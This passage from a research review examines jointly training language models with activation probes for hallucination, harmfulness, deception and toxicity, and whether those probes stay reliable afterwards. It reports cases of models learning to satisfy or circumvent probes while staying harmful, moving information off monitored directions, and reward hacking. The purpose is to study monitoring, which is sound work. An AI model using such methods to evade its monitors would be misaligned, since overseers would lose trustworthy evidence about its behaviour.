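Some of the drop in the probe's score on Qwen may come from a change in the model rather than a failure of the probe. The fine-tuned model had started to treat fiction as fact, and in one test it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The labels still followed the real world, so even a probe that perfectly tracked what the model represented would have scored worse.

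But the results on Llama make this explanation less convincing. In the same kind of test, the gap between the probabilities the models gave to real and made-up things shrank from 78 to 23 percentage points on Llama and from 87 to 31 on Qwen. Both models' answers changed by about the same amount, but only Qwen's probes lost much accuracy. Refitting the probes on ordinary facts would help show whether the direction had moved in Qwen or the model had stopped representing the distinction linearly.

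The loss also depended on which model the adapter was trained on. In their main comparison, Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter on the same documents but on the pre-trained model, before any chat training, and then added its weight changes to the chat model. The old probes' AUROC on Qwen fell only to 0.75. Further training doesn't always lower old probes' scores, which rose to 0.83 with the transplanted adapter and 0.75 with the one trained directly on the chat model after another round of fine-tuning taught the models to conceal their behaviour.

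*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports the largest change of direction among the comparisons with a base model, but doesn't test whether the base model's probe still works after fine-tuning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The task was to tell 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. Across the 28 layers, the mean cosine between the two models was 0.453 for the directions between class averages and 0.445 for the weights of separately fitted probes. Both correspond to an angle of about 63°. Each model's own probe had an AUROC of 1.00.

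So the information was still there, but that doesn't show how well the old probe would have done. If the classes were five standard deviations apart and that separation rotated by 63° without growing, the old probe would keep 45% of it and have an AUROC of 0.94. If the rotation came mostly from separation added in new directions, the old probe might lose nothing. A low cosine between probe weights is especially weak evidence that transfer failed. In Tsatsos's four distilled families, the weights of the base probe and the successor's own probe had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77, but the transferred probe lost at most 0.011 on XSTest.

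The task was also easy for the refitted probes. A classifier that used only the words of the questions had an AUROC of 0.99, so a model would have to be badly damaged before a new probe failed. Tsatsos also tried other checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning, three from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection and a fourth for the Math model, but they barely differed from the base model. Their activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the base probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because a model that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a change. Nabi didn't train the checkpoint in question, so it may differ from the base model by more than one run of reinforcement learning.

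### What this means for a joint run

If probes from several joint runs all work on each other's models, they may simply be detecting an encoding that every run inherited from the same base model, since ordinary fine-tuning often leaves that encoding in place. A good score for the base probe on all the joint models would support this explanation. To attribute a shared representation to joint training, a paper would have to show a gain that appears across the joint runs but not in runs with ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, a small gain would be weak evidence, because instruction tuning alone raised the AUROC of Tsatsos's base probes by as much as 0.027 on one test set and 0.053 on the other.

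A moderate loss is also weak evidence of co-adaptation. Suppose a probe scores 0.88 on its own model and 0.80 on another, a loss of 0.08. The truth probes lost more than twice that much on Qwen3-14B, where no probe was used in training. A failure at the old cutoff is even weaker evidence, given the result for the probe for derivable problems.

These studies don't support a fixed threshold above which a loss becomes suspicious. Tsatsos's probes lost less than 0.02 on either test set after distillation on 800,000 samples, while other probes lost 0.19 with an adapter trained on synthetic documents. The comparison is rough because the properties and models were different, but it suggests that the subject of the training can matter more than the amount.

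Joint training teaches the model about the property that the probe reads. Plain runs only train the model to predict the next token in the same texts, and they may be too weak a comparison because nothing in their loss singles out that property. A stricter control would train the model to answer in words whether each statement is false, using the same labels but no probe, and fit probes only afterward. This training may shift activations near the answer, as reinforcement learning did in the logic problems, so it would be worth measuring transfer at the text positions as well.

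These studies did not measure how far two otherwise identical plain runs drift apart by chance, because Weckauff and colleagues varied the training data and Bersia and Gaintseva kept the seed fixed.

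## Measurements when probe and model are trained together

No published study appears to report swapped scores for a probe and a model that were trained together. The papers on such pairs report matched scores, and a few add a control that narrows the possible explanations. The most detailed results come from Obeso and colleagues, whose streaming detectors flag invented names, dates and citations as a chat model generates text.

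### Training a head and adapters to spot invented entities

The training text consists mainly of long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and looked for evidence that they were right. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

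The linear head gives every token a probability p. But a label covers a whole entity, and the mistake may sit in a single token, such as the last digits of a wrong year. The loss therefore has one part for tokens and another for entities:

L_probe = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ·BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, i indexes tokens, s indexes entities, and cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the head first learns from every token, and later one high score per invented entity is enough.

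The entity part of this loss isn't convex. For an invented entity, it equals the smallest of the losses its tokens would have separately, and the smallest of several convex functions can have more than one local minimum. Training a post hoc head this way may therefore not find the best w, so some of the jointly trained head's advantage could come from having a better one. The token part is convex and dominates early in training, which probably limits how much the two heads can differ for this reason.

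Only the head is trained for the post hoc detector, while the adapters below it are also trained for the joint detector. A penalty based on either next-token loss or KL divergence can protect the model's text generation. Most of the experiments use next-token loss, with a weight λ of 0.01.

### Gains on five chat models

The table compares the two detectors on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The recall columns show recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

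| Model | AUROC, post hoc | AUROC, joint | Recall, post hoc | Recall, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 57.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 54.3% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 53.6% | 62.1% |

Joint training raised AUROC by between 0.038 and 0.056 for every model, and it didn't need much data. The two Llama detectors learned from about 25,000 labelled answers, and the other three from only 2,000 each.

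Most of the gain carried over to other kinds of question. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that the detectors never trained on, the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.873 to 0.906, and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.948 to 0.983. The TriviaQA labels come from known answers, so the adapters can't have gained there just by learning patterns in Claude's annotations. The exception was MATH, where the detector has to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B's AUROC rose only from 0.864 to 0.875, and its recall fell from 68.8% to 64.8%. The smaller Llama improved on both measures.

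A fully co-adapted probe and model could produce all of these results. Evaluating on new questions tests whether the pair generalises to other text, but the probe head still reads activations from the adapters it was trained with.

### Detection against changed behaviour

The adapted model also generates the answers, so Obeso and colleagues measured how the adapters affected Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers over the original's, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

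| Training | AUROC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, model unchanged | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

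The usual setting, next-token loss with λ = 0.01, gives a model that writes noticeably worse than the original. A strong KL penalty avoids this while keeping 90% of the gain in AUROC, and it cuts the divergence by 96% compared with no penalty. Obeso and colleagues recommend it for practical use.

So most of the gain doesn't depend on changing what the model writes. The adapters may mainly take information that the lower layers already computed and carry it to the layer where the head can read it. But they could also be encoding information in a way that only this head can read, using directions that the frozen layers above hardly use. The low divergence is therefore reassuring for users but weak evidence about co-adaptation.

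Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the detection loss can change something the model itself uses. With the head at the last layer and only a weak penalty, the adapted models became more cautious. For example, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match but added that it couldn't confirm the name. The researchers saw this only with the head at that layer, so it may not apply to the detectors in the tables, which read a slightly earlier layer.

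### The two empty cells

With B for the original model and F for the adapted one, the paper gives S(B, B) and S(F, F). For Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact these are 0.867 and 0.905, so the interaction is

0.905 + 0.867 − S(B, F) − S(F, B) = 1.772 − S(B, F) − S(F, B)

If the post hoc head scored 0.90 on the adapted model and the joint head scored 0.87 on the original, the interaction would be close to zero, and the model would simply have become easier to read. If those scores were 0.80 and 0.70, the interaction would be 0.27. Both cases are consistent with the published gain of 0.038. The paper's test of detectors on other models' answers doesn't distinguish them, because it keeps each head with its own adapters.

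Filling the two cells would take very little work, because both heads read the same layer and the test answers all come from the original model. Anyone with the trained weights could swap the heads and rerun the test. A few joint runs on one model with different random seeds would be more useful, because a low score for the joint head on the original model would still have several explanations.

Obeso and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a strict control for the probe's loss. They trained adapters on the same labels to make the model answer in words whether a given sentence contained a hallucination. The answers were barely better than those the model gave without this training, which had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. But they scored only the answers. Fitting a post hoc probe to these models would have shown whether learning the labels without a probe makes the activations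 easier to read.

### A jointly trained detector with a text-only control

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained a similar detector and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. Their models answer questions using documents in the prompt, and a hallucination is anything in the answer that the documents don't support. The questions are about facts that Wikipedia's sources reported after May 2024, so the models can't have learned the answers beforehand.

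The head is a small three-layer neural network that reads the model's middle layer. It has more freedom than a linear probe to fit the quirks of one model. It trains jointly with adapters throughout the model, and the total loss weights hallucination detection and next-token prediction equally. The control model also has adapters, but it learns only to reproduce reference answers, without a detection loss.

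On Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the AUROC for hallucinated tokens from 0.789 to 0.896. Text-only training didn't raise the AUROC on any of the models and lowered it on Llama-3.1-8B, so exposure to this kind of text doesn't explain the gain. But the text-only models weren't trained on the hallucination labels, so the control can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of training through a head. These scores also come from matched pairs of probe and model, as in the work of Obeso and colleagues.

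The models' answers are better evidence that something changed outside the head. Joint training cut Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate from 57.0% to 13.3%, and the jointly trained model was better than the text-only one at recognising which questions the documents could answer. The head only reads activations and doesn't generate text, so the layers that produce the text must have behaved differently. The head and the adapters below it are therefore unlikely to share an encoding that nothing else in the model uses. These results don't show that the head and the upper layers read the same encoding, and adapters in the upper layers also changed during training.

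Here too, preserving the model's ability to write reduced detection performance only slightly. On Qwen3-4B, the standard version reached an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.931 for a version trained only to detect hallucinations.

### Three schedules for the probe

In the detectors described so far, the head and the model are trained together to lower the same loss. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), instead trains them against each other.

 

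The probe learns to tell harmful text from benign text, while the model learns to produce text that the probe classifies as benign. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the same design and describes it in full.

Its harmfulness experiments start from two models that comply with harmful requests. One is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and the other is a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the direction responsible for refusals. At each of 50 steps, the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts. A probe reads one layer and gives each token a score z = w·h + b, which is positive for harmful text, and the adapters train to lower the average of

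max(0, 1 + z)

plus a KL penalty on harmless conversations. This loss contains no labels. It pushes every answer towards the benign side of the probe until z reaches −1. The probe learns separately, from a fixed set of 750 harmful and 750 benign texts that it reads through the current model.

The schedules differ in what happens to the probe after each step of the model.

| Schedule | What adapts | What carries over to the next step |
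|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The model | The original probe and the model's weights |
| Continually updated | Both | The probe's latest weights and the model's weights |
| Retrained from scratch | Both | The model's weights only |

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that a model trained with a frozen probe learned to satisfy the probe while its answers stayed largely harmful. The other two schedules both substantially reduced harmful compliance, with little loss of general ability. The reduction also held under GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that will make a model comply.

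Because the probe is retrained from scratch at every step, the benefit can't depend on a convention that built up in one probe's weights. But the model's weights carry over between steps. If the model begins to encode harmfulness in a way peculiar to that run, each new probe can learn that encoding from the activations. The benefit would then persist, and a probe from another run could still fail on this model.

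The similar results from the two schedules aren't surprising for a linear probe. The probe's own loss is convex, and the continually updated probe trains for 2,000 steps after every change to the model, which has probably erased much of its earlier state. The researchers also tested a detector made of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activations. This detector's fit depends more on its starting point, so the similarity between schedules is more informative for it.

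Another language model judged the answers from their text alone, so the fall in harmfulness can't be an artifact of co-adaptation between the model and the probe. But the answers were not always better in other ways. The trained models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, the modified Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many of Mistral's answers were broken text.

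A second experiment trained Qwen3-14B against continually updated probes for dishonesty, and this time the answers stayed coherent. The researchers measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe at each of 16 layers, and to 0.75 with several such probes at each of those layers. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint from each run.

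### What fresh probes found afterwards

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The table gives the AUROC for harmfulness at the best layer.

| Detector used in training | Schedule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Continually updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Retrained from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 |
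| 16 nonlinear probes | Continually updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Retrained from scratch | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With 250 test texts in each class, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016, so training against one linear probe made no detectable difference. Training against the nonlinear probes may have made harmfulness slightly harder to read, since all four of those scores are below the base model's. Taking only the best layer's score can also hide losses at other layers. In the runs that retrained the probe from scratch, harmfulness became harder to detect at some of the later layers.

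These refitted probes show that the information was still linearly decodable, but not along which direction. The probes used in training rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction under both schedules. A 90° rotation could leave the original probe at chance on the final model, but its performance might drop much less, since the old probes lost very little performance in Tsatsos's distilled models despite large angles between probe weights.

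Scoring the original probe on the final model, and the final probe on the original model, would show how much of the rotation matters. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* doesn't score the updated probe on the base model, so its matrix is incomplete too.

### A sparse autoencoder tuned with a probe

Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, apply joint training to a sparse autoencoder instead of a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from it. The nonzero entries are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts, but a probe that reads z often does worse than one that reads x directly. To close this gap, the researchers took existing autoencoders and trained them further with the loss

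L = MSE(x, x̂) + λ‖z‖₀ + β·BCE(σ(w·z + b), y)

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction x̂, the second counts the nonzero entries of z, and the third is the loss of a linear head that predicts the label y. The language model stays fixed, so any co-adaptation would be between the head and the autoencoder.

On Llama-3.1-8B at layer 17, the AUROC for toxic text rose from 0.830 with the original autoencoder to 0.916 with the tuned one. For the sentiment of short messages, it rose from 0.712 to 0.879. The gains on Gemma-2-2B were smaller. For example, the AUROC for toxicity at layer 13 rose from 0.813 to 0.867.

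Every evaluation in the paper discards the head used in training and fits a new probe to the tuned features. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the original head's weights, and the autoencoder's features did become easier for a linear probe to read.

Refitting the probe doesn't show whether another training run would have put the information in the same features, and the evaluation never applies the original head to a different autoencoder. The autoencoder also helps the refitted probe classify. In four of the five results in the published summary, the refitted probe beats the linear probe on raw activations that Malandri and colleagues treat as an upper bound. It can do so because the autoencoder sets small entries to zero, which makes a linear probe on the features z a nonlinear classifier of the activations x. Tuning may have trained the autoencoder to do part of the detection.

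Public files could fill part of the missing matrix. For each of the 16 tuned autoencoders, Malandri and colleagues released a counterpart trained on the same data with β = 0, which removes the head's influence and makes the counterpart a good plain run. The Gemma files also include the trained heads, so anyone could apply them to the original autoencoders and the β = 0 versions, then compare the scores with those of refitted probes. Swapping heads between seeds would require new training runs because the release has only one tuned autoencoder for each combination of model, layer and task.

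## Measurements when a fixed probe supplies the training signal

A model trained on a fixed probe's score can adapt in different ways depending on whether the probe reads that model's own activations or those of a frozen copy of the base model run on the trained model's text.

### Two ways to raise a probe's score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many texts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring texts more likely. Let π(t) be the probability that the model writes text t, and s(t) the probe's score for that text. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of such a reward into two parts. In simplified form,

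∇E[s] = E[s(t) ∇log π(t)] + E[∇s(t)]

where E is the average over the texts the model writes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first part changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the model's activations so that the same text gets a different score.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer half the time and an invented one the other half, and the probe scores these 0.8 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.5. If the model learns to give the correct answer 80% of the time, the average rises to 0.68. The average also rises to 0.68 if the model keeps giving the same answers at the same rates but its activations shift until the probe scores the invented answer 0.56.

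With a frozen copy, s(t) doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the second part of the gradient is zero, although the trained model's activations may still drift.

In an intermediate design, the probe reads the model in training, but the gradient through the score is blocked. This removes the second part from each update. Fel and colleagues point out that it doesn't freeze the reader, because the activations still change between updates, and that the model may still learn to evade the probe.

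### Reward probes on the trained model's own activations

Prasad and colleagues used the frozen-copy design to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, for 360 steps. One set of probes flags claims that the model has probably invented. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and a second set of probes supplies the reward. The reward probes are small attention networks, which are more flexible than linear probes.

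The researchers expected the flagging probes to work on the trained model's activations, because training never pushed for or against their scores. They were less sure about the reward probes. To test these, they had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decided whether to retract or correct, and the reward probe then picked the highest-scoring response of that kind. They compared the responses the probe picked using the base model's activations with those it picked using the trained model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both sets, and the success rates were essentially the same.

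This suggests that the probes still rank responses in much the same way, but the comparison used a single seed. It also didn't test calibration, since a uniform shift in the scores would leave the same response on top. The test may not be very sensitive to changes in ranking either. Removing best-of-32 selection only slightly weakened the full system, which had cut hallucinations by 58%, so even a much worse ranking might have made little difference.

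The flagging probes were tested on the trained model's activations at a fixed cutoff of 0.7. Their precision was 0.85 to 0.88 and their recall 0.56 to 0.61, depending on whether the system inserted the model's corrections into its text. Without figures for the base model's activations at the same cutoff, it's unclear whether training changed the probes' performance.

A ranking can change after reinforcement learning even when no probe supplies the reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on a coding reward. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half the loss came from the old probe no longer fitting the model. Gemma may have kept its ranking partly because it changed little. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks moved by at most two points,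 and it made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training.

*EDIT* (2026), which trains a language model to grade exam answers, comes closer to a test of calibration. Its reward uses the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigns to each possible mark at every step of the grading. On 200 gradings, the trained model's probabilities had a mean KL divergence of only 0.026 from the frozen copy's. Unlike a ranking test, this comparison would detect a uniform shift towards higher marks. However, it covers only the model's predicted marks, and a separate probe on the activations could behave differently.

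### What a frozen copy leaves open

The model can still learn to write text that the probe overrates, so the results need a check that doesn't use the probe. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, the probe predicts whether a practice task is at the right difficulty for another model, the solver, which should succeed in one to three of eight attempts. After training, the researchers used an unusually direct check: they ran the solver on new tasks and counted its successes.

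With a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of coding tasks at the right difficulty rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. The probe improved the tasks even though it was only a modest classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 0.649 (0.5 is chance). However, 74% of the tasks were now about sorting and ordering, up from 32% before training. Rewarding the lower of two probes' scores reduced this only to 69%, and the share of tasks at the right difficulty fell to about 17%. Sorting and ordering tasks often were at the right difficulty, so the loss of variety wasn't simply a failure of the probe, but training on a single fixed score did little to encourage other topics.

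The researchers also used the same probe and frozen Qwen model to train a different generator, Mistral-7B. The share of suitable coding tasks rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. The probe read Qwen's activations on text that Mistral had written, not Mistral's own activations. The researchers describe this as transfer of the probe across model families, but the result shows that the reward works for another generator and leaves open whether the probe works on another model's activations.

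Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a frozen copy to discourage padding in written reasoning. Their probe detects steps that a model writes after it could already have given the right answer, and responses with too many such steps earn no reward. On coding problems, the share of responses the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A language model that never saw the probe's scores judged 73% of the trained model's responses free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The difference was smaller when a judge compared pairs of responses directly and found the ordinary model's response more padded in 57% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

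Parekh and Goyal also labelled new coding responses and found that the original probe separated them with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training. That is higher than the 0.928 it reached on held-out data when they first fitted it, so the new examples may have been few or unusually clear. In the rest of the study, they scored text by running it through the frozen copy. If they did the same here, the result shows that the trained model's text remained easy to classify, but it doesn't test the trained model's activations.

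### Single, multiple and refitted probes for toxicity

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two ways of using linear toxicity probes to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The base model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the responses the probe scored as least and most toxic became a training pair. The probe had no further part in training. The second method trained the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. The gradient passed through the probe into the model, so training could lower the penalty by changing the model's activations.

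Both methods kept the training probes fixed. Wehner and Fritz also fitted the held-out probes in the table to the base model, but they used different samples and left these probes out of training. The refitted probes are those they fitted to the trained model. The last three columns give AUROC on the trained model's activations.

| Training signal | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
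|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The base model's rate was 22% to 23%, so DPO reduced toxicity, while the penalty only slightly limited the increase from training on toxic comments. All of these results come from one seed. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses.

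Wehner and Fritz were surprised that toxicity remained easier to detect in the model's activations after DPO with probes than after DPO with a text classifier. They suggest that the model keeps the features the probes use because distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones requires them. But in both cases the model is trained only on pairs of texts, and the probe affects it only through the choice of pairs. Noise may explain part of the gap. After training with the classifier, the refitted probes scored 0.096 below the held-out ones, although a linear refit at the same layer could in principle have used the held-out probes' weights. Toxic responses had become rare, so the refit may have had too few of them to learn from.

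The results with the penalty fit the gradient account better. After training with the penalty, the single training probe scored 0.942 and refitted probes reached 0.973. After the same training without the penalty, the training probe scored 0.974. The model may have moved some of the information away from the probe's direction but kept it in linear form. This is a mild example, because the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour. A penalty strong enough to remove the toxicity might also lower the probe's score further.

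Using ten probes instead of one brought little benefit here. The toxicity rate was the same, and refitting a probe after training recovered the lost AUROC anyway.

### Training a model to lie detectably

A toxicity penalty lowers the score of every text, toxic or not, so it doesn't reward the model for separating toxic from non-toxic text. A classification loss uses labels to reward that separation. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* used a classification loss to make deception in Llama 3.1 8B easier to detect.

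During training, the gradient passed through the fixed probe into an adapter on the model. Afterward, the probe did better on new role-playing examples but worse on other kinds of deception. Reducing the adapter's rank from 64 to 32 kept the gain and made the decline smaller, but performance on the other kinds never fully recovered. Starting from a probe fitted to a different dataset gave similar or slightly worse results.

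The write-up does not include results from a refitted probe, which could show whether the model had lost information about the other kinds of deception or had only moved it off the fixed direction. The experimenter put the odds at five to one that the adapter had strengthened something that merely accompanied deception in the role-playing examples.

A reader suggested training the model against a random fixed direction, which would be a useful control. If the adapter made deception equally readable along that direction, the gain would mostly reflect the adapter's ability to write labels into the activations. The same reader proposed training the probe and model together, but the write-up doesn't include results for either experiment.

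### When the original probe stops working

A model trained on a probe's score can become unreadable to that probe. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention and distinguish cases where the information moves to another direction, disappears from the layer, or takes a form that no linear probe can read.

An image model was trained to classify birds with a penalty that discouraged it from using the background. When the penalised direction was fixed, the model's decisions stopped depending on that direction, but its layers began to encode the background along another one. Recomputing the direction during training let the penalty follow this change. This only works if the direction is updated faster than the model can re-encode the information.

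Their language-model results also depend on how the signal reaches the model. In reinforcement learning against reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test), passing the gradient through the probe's score made the original probe much less reliable, even when the training stopped the hacking. A refitted linear probe could still detect the behaviour. When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe remained largely reliable.

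Fel and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on preference pairs, with a penalty on preferences that depended on a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The original direction's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe still separated the examples perfectly. As with the toxicity penalty, most of the drop occurred because the old direction fit the new model less well.

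### A rise from 0.472 to 0.528

A 2026 blog post makes the stronger claim that Qwen3.6-27B, when trained against two fixed probes, learned something along a direction those probes couldn't detect. The experimenters fitted one probe for hallucination and another for weak reasoning, then used DPO to train the model towards responses that scored lower on both. After fixing the error that had kept the adapters from loading, they tested 11 checkpoints, including the untrained model. The original probes' AUROCs stayed at about 0.50 and 0.34, while the AUROC of a probe refitted at each checkpoint rose from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 steps.

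The values are too close to chance to support this. With n examples in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 1/√(6n), or 0.04 for n = 100. Distinguishing 0.528 from chance at the 95% level would take about 800 examples in each class, and distinguishing the first score from the last would take about 400 if the two were independent. Testing every checkpoint on the same examples would reduce the error of the difference, but by an unknown amount. The post doesn't report confidence intervals or the size of the test set.

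The steady rise across checkpoints is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run have similar weights and share much of their error. By the post's own figures, the rise barely accelerated, from 0.026 over the first 100 steps to 0.030 over the last 100, although the post describes it as 2.6 times steeper in the second half of training.

The flat scores of the original probes don't show that training hid anything from them either. Before training, the hallucination probe was already at chance on this test set, so it had no detection ability to lose, and the reasoning probe, at 0.34, ranked most pairs backwards. The experimenters also didn't measure the angle between the old and refitted probes, so the claim about a new direction is based only on the scores. The evidence would be much stronger if an original probe had started well above chance and then fallen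 while a refitted probe held its score.

### Whether a training probe can still serve as a test

Some safety researchers want developers to keep probes out of training altogether, because they worry that auditors would lose evidence they can trust. If training has shaped a model's answers, an auditor can check its written reasoning, and if training has shaped that too, its activations. Once training has also shaped the activations, a low deception score could mean that the deception has gone or that the probe no longer detects it. These researchers also expect commercial pressure to favour any method that appears to fix a problem like reward hacking, unless someone has already shown that the method only hides it.

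Defenders of this research reply that activations can be tested in many ways, and that breaking one probe needn't break the others. They also point to reward models, which are close to being linear probes on a model's last layer. Developers have long trained models on reward model scores without obviously ruining other probes. The defenders therefore want experiments to establish which tools survive which kinds of training before anyone rules the methods out.

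Fel and colleagues propose levels of monitoring that make the disagreement easier to test. After training, an auditor can reuse the original linear probe, refit it, try a nonlinear probe, move to another layer, or have a separate model read the text. In the bird experiment, after one erasure method was applied during training, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 at the treated layer and a refitted linear probe had 0.59. A nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. A failed linear refit therefore isn't enough to show that the information is gone. But auditors can't try every possible probe or model, and they may not know which one to trust.

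The two sides disagree least about frozen copies. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to evade the probe. They say that learning the desired behaviour was easier for their model than fooling the probe, but that this could change with more training. Their work and that of Fel and colleagues come from Goodfire, a company that develops this kind of training, so independent replication would be especially useful.

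Refitting the probe during training is more contentious. Each refit locates the information again after the model has moved it, and further training then puts optimization pressure on the new encoding too. Some researchers who accept training against a fixed probe worry that repeating this cycle will eventually make the property hard for any probe to read. Fel and colleagues found that rewards from a fixed direction on a frozen copy preserved monitoring better than continuously updated probes did. In the earlier harmfulness experiments, however, training against one updated linear probe did not detectably change what new probes could read.

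Even when a training probe keeps its AUROC, its average score is poor evidence that the behaviour has improved, because training optimised that score. An independent measure, such as the solver runs for practice tasks, avoids this problem. A held-out probe is only a partial substitute if it uses the same layer and the same kind of labels, since it may depend on much the same information as the training probe. A held-out probe also loses some independence if developers use its score to choose between checkpoints or training runs.

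## Dividing a training gain between model and probe

If joint training raises an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, researchers may want to know how much of the extra 0.10 came from the model and how much from the probe. The four cells of the matrix allow this split, but the result depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the probe first.

### Two orders and their average

In the earlier hypothetical high-transfer result, changing the model first raises the score from 0.80 to 0.88, and then changing the probe raises it to 0.90. The model's share of the gain is therefore 0.08 and the probe's is 0.02. Changing the probe first raises the score to 0.81, and then changing the model raises it to 0.90, so the model's share is 0.09 and the probe's is 0.01.

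Neither order is more correct, so one compromise is to average the splits they give. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among the people who produced it. The table shows it for both invented results.

| Result | Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High transfer | Model first | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| High transfer | Probe first | 0.09 | 0.01 |
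| High transfer | Average | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Low transfer | Model first | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Low transfer | Probe first | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Low transfer | Average | 0.135 | −0.035 |

The two orders always differ by exactly the interaction, because whichever change comes second collects all of it. Averaging gives each side half:

model's share = model effect + interaction / 2

probe's share = probe effect + interaction / 2

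For high transfer, the interaction is only 0.01, so the order hardly matters and the average is a fair summary. For low transfer, the interaction is 0.29, almost three times the whole gain. Averaging attributes a gain of 0.135 to the model, although the base probe scores slightly worse on the fine-tuned model than on the base model. That gain comes entirely from the model's half of the interaction (0.145), which the model and probe produce only together.

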